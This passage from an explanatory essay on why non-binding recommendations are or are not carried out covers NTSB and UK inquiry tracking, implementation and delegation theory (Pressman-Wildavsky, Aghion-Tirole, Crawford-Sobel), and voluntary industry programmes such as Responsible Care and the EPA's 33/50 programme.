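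The Australian Institute of Criminology, a federal agency, has monitored deaths in custody since 1992 because the commission recommended it. In its latest annual figures, for the year to June 2025, 33 of the 113 people who died in custody were Indigenous, the highest number of Indigenous deaths since its records began in 1979–80. The commission investigated 99 deaths, or roughly 10 or 11 a year.

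This comparison overstates the failure inside prisons, because there are now far more Indigenous prisoners. Their share of all prisoners has risen from about 14% in 1991 to more than a third today. Safer cells and better supervision may well have saved lives. But the commission's central finding was that too many Aboriginal people were in custody, and that problem has become much worse, whatever share of the recommendations governments have implemented.

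### The American accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot make rules, fine anyone or order an airline to change a part. Yet it reports that recipients have responded acceptably to more than 80% of its recommendations, of which it has issued over 15,000 since 1967. Its procedure works as follows:

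1. The Board addresses each numbered recommendation to a named body that has the power to act on it, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying.
2. If the recommendation goes to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the law gives the department 90 days to reply in writing. It must say whether it will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none. It has to give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The Board asks companies and states to reply too, but this law does not oblige them to.
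3. The Board grades the reply. An "open" recommendation can have an acceptable or unacceptable response, and the Board closes it only when it has judged the final action. It publishes the grades.
4. If the FAA agrees, it can write a binding rule for every airline. A safety improvement then does not depend on each airline's goodwill.
5. If the FAA refuses, the Board can repeat the recommendation after the next accident and take its complaint to Congress.

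This procedure supplies much of what the British and Australian follow-ups lacked. Armstrong's department and the Whitley Council reported on their own work, whereas the FAA has to satisfy an outside body that continues to track its response. Airlines and manufacturers also bear most of the cost of many recommendations the FAA adopts, but Fulton had asked senior administrators to share their own posts.

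The system can work quickly. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. On 11 March the Board urged the FAA to close a nearby helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use. The FAA announced permanent restrictions within days. The agency controlled the airspace directly, and inaction would have been very hard to defend after so many deaths.

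Recommendations can also go unheeded for years when they are expensive to carry out. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the expense. In 1996 a cargo fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and in 1998 the FAA made the equipment compulsory. The Board had wanted automatic controls to prevent train collisions since around 1970, but most railways acted only after Congress required them to in 2008, following a crash in California that killed 25 people.

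The acceptance rate may also overstate the Board's influence. The Board both writes the recommendations and grades the responses, so it could raise its score by asking for less or by accepting weaker alternatives. Long-running disputes do not count against the rate until the Board closes them. It is also unclear how many of the improvements regulators would have made after a crash anyway. Still, outsiders can read an individual recommendation and its grade and decide whether they agree, which Sheldon could not do with Fulton's.

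### British inquiry tracking up to 2026

British inquiries have had no comparable system. An inquiry usually ceases to exist once it reports, so it cannot press the government to respond. UK Parliament quotes Deborah Coles of INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, describing inquiry findings left on a shelf while individuals try to keep them alive. According to UK Parliament, a House of Lords committee proposed in 2024 a new parliamentary committee to monitor the government's responses and make sure that it carried out the recommendations it had accepted.

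In September 2024, the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, recommended a legal duty on the government to keep a public record of recommendations and of what it had done about them. In February 2025 the government promised a public record of inquiry recommendations made since 2024, but it did not immediately commit to the legal duty.

The *Fuller Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2026), released in March, is an example of this tracking. It covers the inquiry into David Fuller, a hospital maintenance worker who abused bodies in mortuaries. Readers can filter the inquiry's recommendations by the government's response (accepted in full, accepted in principle or under consideration) and separately by whether the work is complete. This improves on the 1981 refusal to publish a table because it distinguishes accepting a recommendation from carrying it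 out. But the government runs the dashboard and reports its own progress on it, whereas under the American system an outside body would decide whether the action was good enough.

One British inquiry kept pressure on the government by staying open after its main report. Brian Langstaff, who led the inquiry into infected blood given to National Health Service patients, published that report in May 2024, then held further hearings on compensation and published an additional report in July 2025. The government announced changes to the compensation scheme that month. This worked because the inquiry still had a chairman, staff and public attention. Supervising every set of recommendations this way would be expensive, and an inquiry cannot stay open for the decades that some reforms take.

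Parliament was still working out its own part in June 2026, when a Commons committee questioned Lord Norton, who chaired the Lords committee of 2024, about how Parliament should deal with public inquiries. In the transcript, published in the House of Commons' *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry (Stage 1)* (2026), the committee's chairman describes its members as only just starting that work.

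## Theories of implementation and delegation since 1973

Wilson's senior officials disliked part of the Fulton plan and had their own reasons to weaken it. But a programme can also fail when everyone involved supports it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, two American political scientists, described such a failure in their book *Implementation* (1973), and other researchers later studied how people change policies as they carry them out. Economists later modelled a related problem, in which one party has the right to decide and another has the information.

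### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised Oakland, California, about $23 million in grants and loans, mostly for public works such as a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. It hoped to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minority groups. Three years later it had spent only about $3 million, and few of the jobs existed.

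According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the case, Pressman and Wildavsky traced the programme's failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve the programme and then keep to what they had agreed. Nobody had set out to block it, but even participants who supported it could delay it because they had more urgent work or disagreed about procedure.

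Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each is reached independently with probability $p$, the chance of reaching all of them is $p^{70}$.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.0006 |

If carrying out a recommendation takes seven agreements and each is 90% likely, the chance of success is below half. An implementing party can therefore endorse guidance sincerely and still not carry it out. By the same arithmetic, recommendations should do better when one body can act alone, as the FAA did when it closed the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport. A recommendation that needs all nine of Australia's federal, state and territory governments to act has a 63% chance of success even if each is 95% likely to do so.

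Elinor Bowen replied that participants who are refused once can ask again. If each request succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of getting all 70 agreements with one attempt at each is about one in six million. With up to three attempts, the chance of each agreement rises to $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$, and the chance of all 70 to about 0.57. Organisers can also combine the 70 agreements into seven packages. If each package has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all seven is 0.48, compared with 0.0006 for 70 separate agreements at 90% each.

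Decisions may also be correlated, because participants watch each other and respond to the same political climate. Suppose the climate is good 90% of the time, and each participant agrees with probability 99% in a good climate and 9% in a bad one. The average probability of agreement is still 90%, but the chance of all 70 agreements rises to about 45%. This is why it can help to start with the participants most likely to agree and build a bandwagon.

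Correlation between one participant's successive answers has the opposite effect. If 5% of participants have a lasting reason to refuse, such as a lack of money, the chance of success can't exceed 0.03 however often the organisers ask. Repeated requests work best when the reason for refusing is temporary, such as a busy week or a mislaid file. The British government asked the West Indian assemblies for reform for ten years, and their reasons for refusing the costlier measures hardly changed.

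All these probabilities are illustrative. Alexander (1989) concluded in *Improbable Implementation* that the original result depends on its assumptions and that the probability estimates have no empirical basis. The calculation also treats success as all or nothing, although a terminal that opened late with half the expected jobs would still be a partial success.

*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) defines implementation as beginning only after a government has passed legislation and committed funds, or a court has ruled. The Oakland programme had legal authority and money, so its case leaves out a further difficulty for non-binding guidance. A ministry that only recommends something may have neither. The implementing party must then also agree to find the money, which may be the agreement it is least likely to give.

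### Discretion at the front line

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other government employees who deal directly with the public. They usually have more cases than they can handle properly, and their managers can't watch most of what they do. The employees cope by making people wait, taking easy cases first and sorting people quickly into types. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, because they determine what the public receives.

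The council in the fire-door example resolves to inspect 1,000 doors a year but hires two inspectors who can examine only 600 properly. They could examine 600 and leave the rest, glance at all 1,000, or concentrate on blocks where the caretaker answers the phone. Tenants would get quite different protection in each case. Glancing at all 1,000 would look best in the council's records, since the inspectors could truthfully report 1,000 visits.

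Ambiguity gives implementers significant authority over how they carry out a policy, according to *Factors Influencing Policy Implementation*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. But precise wording doesn't remove their discretion, because someone still has to decide whether a particular door is safe. Lipsky's account predicts that new guidance without new staff will mostly shift effort from one task to another. If the ministry asks the same two inspectors to check smoke alarms too, they will probably check fewer doors.

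Discretion can also improve on official policy. In Chittagong in 1943, a junior official opened free kitchens while Bengal's ministers were still avoiding a declaration of famine. Lipsky's theory explains why such officials can depart from policy but is less helpful in predicting whether they will improve on it or make it worse. It also explains less about guidance that one senior person can carry out with a single decision, or about why the council endorsed the inspections.

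Najam reviewed three decades of implementation research and grouped the variables behind success and failure into five clusters: the policy's content, its institutional context, the implementers' commitment, their capacity, and the support of clients and coalitions. Pressman, Wildavsky and Lipsky are most useful on context and capacity. Economic models make commitment easier to analyse because they specify what each party wants and what it would gain by following someone else's advice.

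### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever her officials put in front of her has formal authority, while her officials have real authority. In their model, who has real authority depends on who has information.

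Suppose that a ministry and a council have to choose one of several fire-safety projects, or do nothing. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are bad enough that a party with no information would rather do nothing than guess. The model then works as follows:

1. Each side investigates. The ministry learns what all the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the council does so with probability $e$. A higher probability costs more effort.
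2. The side without formal authority can recommend a project.
3. The side with formal authority chooses. If it is informed, it picks its own favourite. If it isn't, it accepts the other side's recommendation.

The ministry's favourite project is worth $B$ to the ministry. The council's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to the ministry on average, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. (A similar number, $\beta$, gives the share of its own best payoff that the council gets from the ministry's favourite.) If the ministry has formal authority, its expected payoff before the cost of investigating is

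$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B.$$

In the second term, the ministry is uninformed and approves the council's proposal, so the council has real authority without the formal right to decide. Now give formal authority to the council, as in non-binding guidance. The ministry's expected payoff becomes

$$e\alpha B + (1-e)EB.$$

The ministry's recommendation now determines the choice only when the ministry is informed and the council isn't, which happens with probability $(1-e)E$. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives $Ee(1-\alpha)B$. With effort levels held fixed, formal authority therefore benefits the ministry only when both sides are informed and want different things.

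However, effort will change because a council that knows the ministry may overrule it has less reason to investigate. The next table shows this for a simple case where each side values its favourite at 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, and investigating reduces the investigator's payoff by 0.625 times the square of the probability of success.

| | Interests agree 0.7, ministry decides | Interests agree 0.7, council decides | Interests agree 0.4, ministry decides | Interests agree 0.4, council decides |
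| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry becomes informed | 64% | 29% | 73% | 22% |
| Council becomes informed | 29% | 64% | 22% | 73% |
| Ministry's favourite goes ahead on its information | 64% | 11% | 73% | 6% |
| Ministry's payoff after costs | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

When the ministry's and the council's interests are fairly close, the ministry does slightly better without the right to decide. It rarely gets its favourite project, but the council works harder to find a decent one and the ministry saves effort. When their interests are further apart, the ministry loses about a quarter of its payoff by giving up formal authority.

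Aghion and Tirole list several things that can shift real authority to the implementing party even when the central authority keeps the formal right to decide, including overload, urgent decisions and having several superiors. Wilson's declining attention to the Fulton reforms fits their model as a fall in $E$. In Deimen and Szalay's related model, the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority.

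In the model, a subordinate whose interests diverge enough from its superior's will hide information that could help the superior overrule it. Maldonado, who seized settlers' letters to the king, was hiding information from a superior who could replace him. An independent council, by contrast, gains from keeping the ministry informed, because it can use the ministry's advice when its own investigation fails and ignore it otherwise. Aghion and Tirole warn that independent parties may not always be so open, for instance when they could get money by withholding information.

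In another model of delegation, a superior lets a subordinate act without approval but can step in later at a cost. The superior steps in only when the gain exceeds that cost. Parliament was in roughly this position with the West Indian assemblies until 1833, when it intervened at a cost of £20 million in compensation. In this model, an implementing party can ignore guidance with little risk until the central authority has enough at stake to justify intervening. A legislative threat should therefore work better when legislation is easy to pass and enforce.

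The model's biggest omission is implementation, since it assumes that the chosen project is carried out. Armstrong could accept a decision on grading and then control the staff who turned it into something else, but the council in this model has no such option. Aghion and Tirole also point out that their model covers the search for good projects, not ordinary monitoring. Closer checking should improve behaviour when both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. Annual fire-door inspections are closer to that case than to a search for new ideas.

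### A ministry that can only advise

Guidance may also fail because the implementing party has reason to think the central authority is exaggerating. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different result. In the case of non-binding guidance, the ministry is the adviser and the council is the decision-maker.

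In the standard example, the ministry knows the level of inspection that would be best for the council, a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The council knows only that every value is equally likely. The council wants its level $a$ to equal $\theta$, but the ministry wants it to equal $\theta + b$, so $b$ measures the ministry's bias towards more inspection. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between $a$ and the level it wants. The ministry's message does not itself change either side's loss, and nobody can check whether it is true.

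The ministry can't give exact advice that the council will believe. Suppose the ministry wants 0.1 more inspection than the council does ($b = 0.1$), and the council takes every figure at face value. When the right level for the council is 0.5, the ministry will say 0.6. If the council learns to subtract 0.1, the ministry will say 0.7. Vague advice avoids this problem. The ministry can credibly report that the need is "low" or "high", because reporting a low need as high would produce more inspection than even the ministry wants.

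Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the boundaries between the categories. The council responds to each message with the midpoint of its range. At a boundary $\theta_n$, the ministry has to be equally happy with the responses on either side, which gives

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b.$$

Each range is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the first of $N$ ranges has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. The first range has a positive length only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$, so this is the condition for $N$ distinct messages. Dean (2017), also in lectures titled *Cheap Talk*, obtains an equivalent limit for a version with the bias on the other side.

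For $b = 0.1$, two messages are possible because $2 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, which is below 1. The boundary between them is 0.3. The council chooses 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". At the boundary, the ministry would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from either choice. A third message is impossible because $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 1.2$. For $b = 0.25$, even two messages are impossible because the product is exactly 1. The ministry's advice is then useless, and the council always chooses 0.5.

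Even rough advice can greatly reduce the council's average loss, from 0.083 with no information to 0.031 with two messages and a bias of 0.1. If the council could commit to doing exactly what the ministry asked, its loss would fall to 0.01, and the ministry would get the level it wanted. But once the ministry had honestly asked for 0.6, the council would know that 0.5 suited it better. A formal endorsement could therefore benefit both sides when they made it, even though the council would have a reason to break it every time advice arrived.

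The main prediction is that guidance carries more information when the two sides want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem was correct. There is always another equilibrium in which the council ignores the ministry and the ministry has no reason to say anything useful. Both sides in this example would be better off with informative advice, but they may still end up in the equilibrium without it.

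The type of decision matters too. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models a choice between accepting and rejecting a project. If the adviser's bias is small and the decision maker has no information of its own, advice has the same result as letting the adviser decide. A recommendation to abolish an offence might therefore hold even if one on how much to spend on prisons would not.

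An adviser's ranking of options can also be credible when its requests for more are not. In Wolitzky's example, a seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. Saying that both are excellent would convince nobody, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Under the example's assumptions, that information raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a commission that always wants more reform might be believed when it says which of its 339 recommendations matters most. Wolitzky doubts that an adviser with even a slight preference between the options would be this honest, and a commission probably has such preferences.

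In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already has its information and can't prove any of it. An adviser that has to pay for information may never collect the details that the other side would discount. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* shows that, where coarser information is available and costs less, such an adviser passes on everything it learns. Vague guidance could therefore come from a ministry that withheld nothing but didn't investigate closely. An adviser that can supply evidence is in a stronger position. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. The National Transportation Safety Board is closer to those models, since airlines and regulators can examine the wreckage and data behind its recommendations.

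Endorsements can matter for a different reason when several parties have to act together. Dean describes villagers who can each hunt or stay at home. Each gains 1 if everyone hunts and nothing otherwise. A villager who hunts also loses an amount known only to that villager, equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1. In a group of ten, nobody hunts if they cannot talk first, because each fears that someone else will stay at home. If they can announce their intentions, everyone who would lose at most 1 can say yes, and they all hunt if everyone does. A public pledge with no penalty for breaking it works because nobody gains by saying yes and then staying at home. It would not work if a villager could share the meat without hunting.

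### A council that knows more than the ministry

The implementing party often has better information than the central authority. Bengal's district officers knew more about hunger in their villages than the provincial government did, and Whitehall's officials knew more about civil service jobs than Wilson did. Dessein (2002) asked whether a central authority that has control should get advice from the implementing party and then decide, or let that party decide. Dessein found that the authority should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to its own uncertainty.

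The fire-door model shows why if the roles are reversed, so that the council knows $\theta$ and the ministry decides. If the ministry asks for advice, it gets only a few vague messages. If it delegates the decision, the council uses everything it knows, but the result is always $b$ away from what the ministry wants, for a loss of $b^2$.

| Difference in aims, $b$ | Most messages possible | Ministry's average loss if it takes advice | Ministry's loss if it delegates |
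| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegation is better until $b$ reaches about 0.29. The council becomes unable to give useful advice at a lower $b$, but up to 0.29 its biased choice is still better than the ministry's guess. Below 0.29, a ministry that lacks control is no worse off, because it would have delegated the decision anyway. At 0.5, lacking control triples its loss, from 0.083 to 0.25.

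This suggests that non-binding guidance does least harm when the two sides roughly agree and most of the relevant knowledge is local. Conditions were nearly the opposite in London's dispute with the West Indian assemblies. Planters knew more about their estates, but the reforms went sharply against their interests, and London didn't need local knowledge to decide that women should not be flogged.

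The calculation assumes that the ministry can learn only what the council chooses to tell it. Taking control becomes more attractive if the ministry can send its own inspectors. If the ministry has some control, it may also be able to trade part of it for better information. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that when two activities complement each other, a principal can get better information about one by giving the agent control of the other. For example, the ministry might let the council design its inspection rounds in return for more honest reports of how much repair work the doors need.

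Dessein found that a principal who delegates a decision but keeps a veto is usually worse off for keeping it, unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because the informed party distorts its proposals to get them past the veto. The Crown kept a veto over the West Indian assemblies, where the conflict probably was extreme, but when it vetoed Jamaica's slave code of 1826, it blocked the code's concession on slave evidence along with its restrictions on missionaries.

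## Voluntary compliance and industry programmes since 1988

The villagers in Dean's model kept their word because none of them could share the meat without hunting. People who receive guidance are often more tempted to ignore it, because they can benefit when others comply. A tax evader can still drive on roads that others paid for, and a chemical company can benefit from a reputation that its competitors earned by polluting less. Since the late 1980s, political scientists have studied why people comply anyway, and economists have tested whether companies that promised to cut pollution did so.

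### Why people comply when they could avoid it

Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, developed the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of taxation from republican Rome to modern Australia. Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them, but their compliance is only "quasi" voluntary because the state can punish those it catches evading. Levi argued that people pay if they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and most other taxpayers will pay too. Compliance with Australia's income tax weakened in the 1970s, when other taxpayers could see wealthy people avoiding tax through artificial schemes.

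Compliance can therefore depend on what people expect others to do. Suppose the ministry asks 100 councils to inspect fire doors. Thirty will inspect whatever happens, 50 will inspect if they expect at least 60 others to do so, and 20 never will. If everyone expects 80 councils to inspect, 80 will, but if everyone expects only 30, only 30 will, even though the councils' views on fire safety are the same in both cases. In Levi's theory, punishing evaders matters partly because it reassures people who are willing to comply that others will too. With non-binding guidance, that reassurance has to come from something else, such as published results.

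The government's own conduct also matters. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, defines a trustworthy government first of all as one that keeps its promises. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, add that people who accept officials' right to govern are more likely to defer to them and obey the law. Levi and colleagues distinguish this sense of obligation from the compliance it is supposed to produce, because someone can feel obliged to comply and still not do so.

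Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) provides the best-known evidence for the link. Tyler, a psychologist, surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted.

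Tyler's measure has the same weakness as the clinicians' reports on guidelines, because people who respect the law may be less willing to admit breaking it. Levi's *Legitimating beliefs* finds a similar pattern in African countries, where people who saw their government as effective and fair were more willing to defer to the tax authority. That study also relies on what people say rather than on what they paid. It is unclear how much of this applies to companies, whose managers may feel a duty to obey but also answer to shareholders.

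### The managerial and enforcement views

States rarely face punishment for breaking treaties, yet they seem to keep most of them. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave an optimistic explanation. They argued that a state usually intends to comply with a treaty because it negotiates the terms and chooses whether to sign. When it fails to comply, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, that the government lacks the money, staff or control over its citizens to carry it out, or that the changes take time. On this managerial view, sanctions are costly and seldom address the cause, so the remedy is to clarify the rules, monitor results and help states that are struggling.

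George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that states promised little. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. A state can fully comply with a shallow treaty without changing anything. According to their argument, known as the enforcement view, a deeper treaty needs a stronger penalty because each state has more to gain by cheating while the others comply.

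An invented example shows why the depth of an agreement matters. Two countries share a polluted lake. If one cuts its pollution by $x$ units, the cut costs it $x^2$ and benefits the other country by $10x$. If both cut by 1 unit, each gains 9 a year, and a country that cheats for a year saves 1. Both do best if each cuts by 5 units. Each then gains 25 a year, but a country that cheats for a year also saves 25. The two countries may therefore settle for a small cut that they are certain to make. Their compliance would be perfect, even though they had agreed to cut less than would be best for both.

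The views are compatible, since a state can lack both staff and motivation, but they imply different failures. Lack of capacity should cause trouble even when a promise requires little sacrifice, whereas temptation should cause it mainly when the sacrifice is large. The West Indian assemblies' conduct fits the enforcement view better, because they passed laws on slave registration, which needed considerable administration, but resisted giving enslaved people the right to buy their freedom, which threatened the labour supply. A wider test is difficult because governments that expect weak enforcement may never sign deep agreements.

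### How much a threatened law is worth

In 1998, the American economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled how the threat of legislation affects voluntary agreements to reduce pollution. In their model, a regulator offers a firm an agreement, and if they do not agree, the legislature passes a binding law with probability $p$. If the law would cost the firm $L$, refusing costs it $pL$ on average, so it will accept an agreement that costs no more than $pL$.

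Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would make a firm cut its pollution by 50% at a cost of $10 million. The firm could make the same cut voluntarily for $7 million, because it could choose its own methods. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, the firm will accept a voluntary cut of $a$ percent when

$$7\left(\frac{a}{50}\right)^2 \le 10p.$$

| Chance of a law | Most the firm will pay | Largest cut it will accept | Average cut without an agreement |
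| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $9 million | 57% | 45% |
| 60% | $6 million | 46% | 30% |
| 20% | $2 million | 27% | 10% |
| 5% | $0.5 million | 13% | 2.5% |

A regulator that cares only about the size of the cut should accept any cut above the figure in the last column. At a 20% chance of a law, the two sides could settle on a cut anywhere between 10% and 27%, depending on who bargains better. A voluntary agreement can achieve more than waiting for the legislature, but it will still be weak if the threat of a law is weak. Canning's warning to the West Indian assemblies mentioned no law or date, so they probably estimated $p$ to be low.

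The chance of a law can also fall after the firm has signed. Suppose the firm agreed to a 40% cut, costing about $4.5 million, when the chance was 60%. An election then reduces the chance to 20%, and the firm would pay at most $2 million. If there is no penalty for leaving, it has a reason to withdraw, or to stay in the programme and stop spending. It would probably keep equipment it had already installed and mostly cut work it had not started and spending that recurs every year.

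The calculation assumes that one firm's agreement removes the threat of a law. In an industry of 100 firms, a single firm's decision to join might reduce the chance of a law by only 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $60,000 to that firm in this example. It would do better to let the other 99 make the effort. In a later model by Segerson and Na Li Dawson, some firms cut pollution even though others free-ride, because they know that the programme would otherwise fail and the law would follow.

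Firms also need to believe that the regulator won't impose the law anyway. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* compares cases from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and finds that firms and regulators carry out agreements when regulators can credibly commit to them. This is harder where power is divided among many bodies and outside groups can easily reopen a decision. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) reports that in 1995 German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. A new government introduced one in 1999, although manufacturers paid reduced rates.

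### Decoupling, and how to test for it

A firm that regrets signing an agreement can keep the policy on paper without doing what it promised. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that comes from a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many policies, job titles and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. When such a policy would interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart. It describes its goals vaguely, avoids close inspection and assumes that everyone is acting in good faith. The council in the fire-door example could appoint a safety officer and publish an inspection policy, but give the officer no inspectors. This need not involve lying, since the councillors may sincerely believe that the officer is dealing with the matter.

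To detect decoupling, researchers need to know what members would have done outside the programme. They can't simply compare members with non-members, because companies choose whether to join. A company that already plans to cut pollution may join for the credit, which makes the programme look effective. A heavy polluter may join because it needs a better image, which makes the programme look useless or even harmful.

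American researchers had unusually good data for this problem. Since 1987, larger factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The factories estimate these figures themselves, but both members and non-members have to report.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the association's stated reasons included avoiding regulation that would cost more than voluntary cuts.

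Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but none of them set a level of pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

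There was still reason to think the programme might work, because executives met regularly and could embarrass a colleague whose company was falling behind. The meetings also spread technical knowledge, and some managers may have come to care more about pollution. King and Lenox tested whether these informal pressures were enough, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

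Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, and so were firms that polluted more than others in the same business. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox accounted for firms' choice to join by using fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. With this control, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But membership rose only from 130 firms to 160 between 1990 and 1996, so this test relied on a small number of firms that joined or left and could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

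The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and the trade association could truthfully have advertised the improvement. King and Lenox found that non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. They suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, but other changes in the 1990s could also explain the pattern.

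Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a different method based on instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, which would then also cover its plant in Louisiana. If the programme works, pollution in Louisiana should fall even without local pressure there.

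Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. That increase equals about four years of progress at the average rate of decline in their sample. An earlier draft of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published study estimated a 15.1% increase in pollution intensity, which is outside that range, so the size of the estimated effect evidently depends on the sample and the method.

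The instruments have weaknesses too. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, raising pollution there whether or not it had joined Responsible Care. For companies with a single plant, the researchers had to use other factors, such as membership of the trade association before 1989, and those members may always have differed from other companies. The claim that the programme increased pollution is therefore doubtful. A much safer conclusion is that neither team found a reduction, and that the earlier draft's range makes a large one unlikely.

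The programme seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar approach on 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. This is consistent with the enforcement view. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while much of the harm from routine toxic releases falls on neighbours, so companies had more reason to follow advice on preventing explosions.

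### The 33/50 programme

Under the 33/50 programme, the EPA began writing to company chief executives in 1991, asking them to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to set their own targets and could leave without penalty. The agency reported that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

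Some of that success would have happened anyway. Because the baseline was 1988, cuts made before the programme existed also counted towards the goal. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and federal law was already phasing them out. Publicity also influenced companies. Resources' *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation* describes how, after an advertisement named major polluters, the most prominent companies immediately went to the EPA and promised to improve.

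In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Khanna and Damon studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. They estimated each company's probability of joining from its characteristics, then used that probability instead of its actual decision to explain its releases. They estimated that participation reduced releases of the target chemicals by about 28%. Companies joined for public recognition and to avoid future legal liabilities and regulatory costs. Participation lowered their immediate return on investment but raised investors' expectations of long-run profit.

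Later studies reached different conclusions, partly because they compared different groups. The table shows the fall in releases between 1991 and 1995, as reported in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), with numbers of companies or plants in brackets.

| Group | Joined | Did not join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% (1,287) | 30.4% (6,143) |
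| Companies listed on the stock market, in the study's sample | 42.4% (197) | 43.6% (171) |
| All plants of participating companies | 52.3% (1,060) | 39.5% (5,751) |
| Plants of participating companies, in the study's sample | 46.3% (126) | 42.8% (1,908) |

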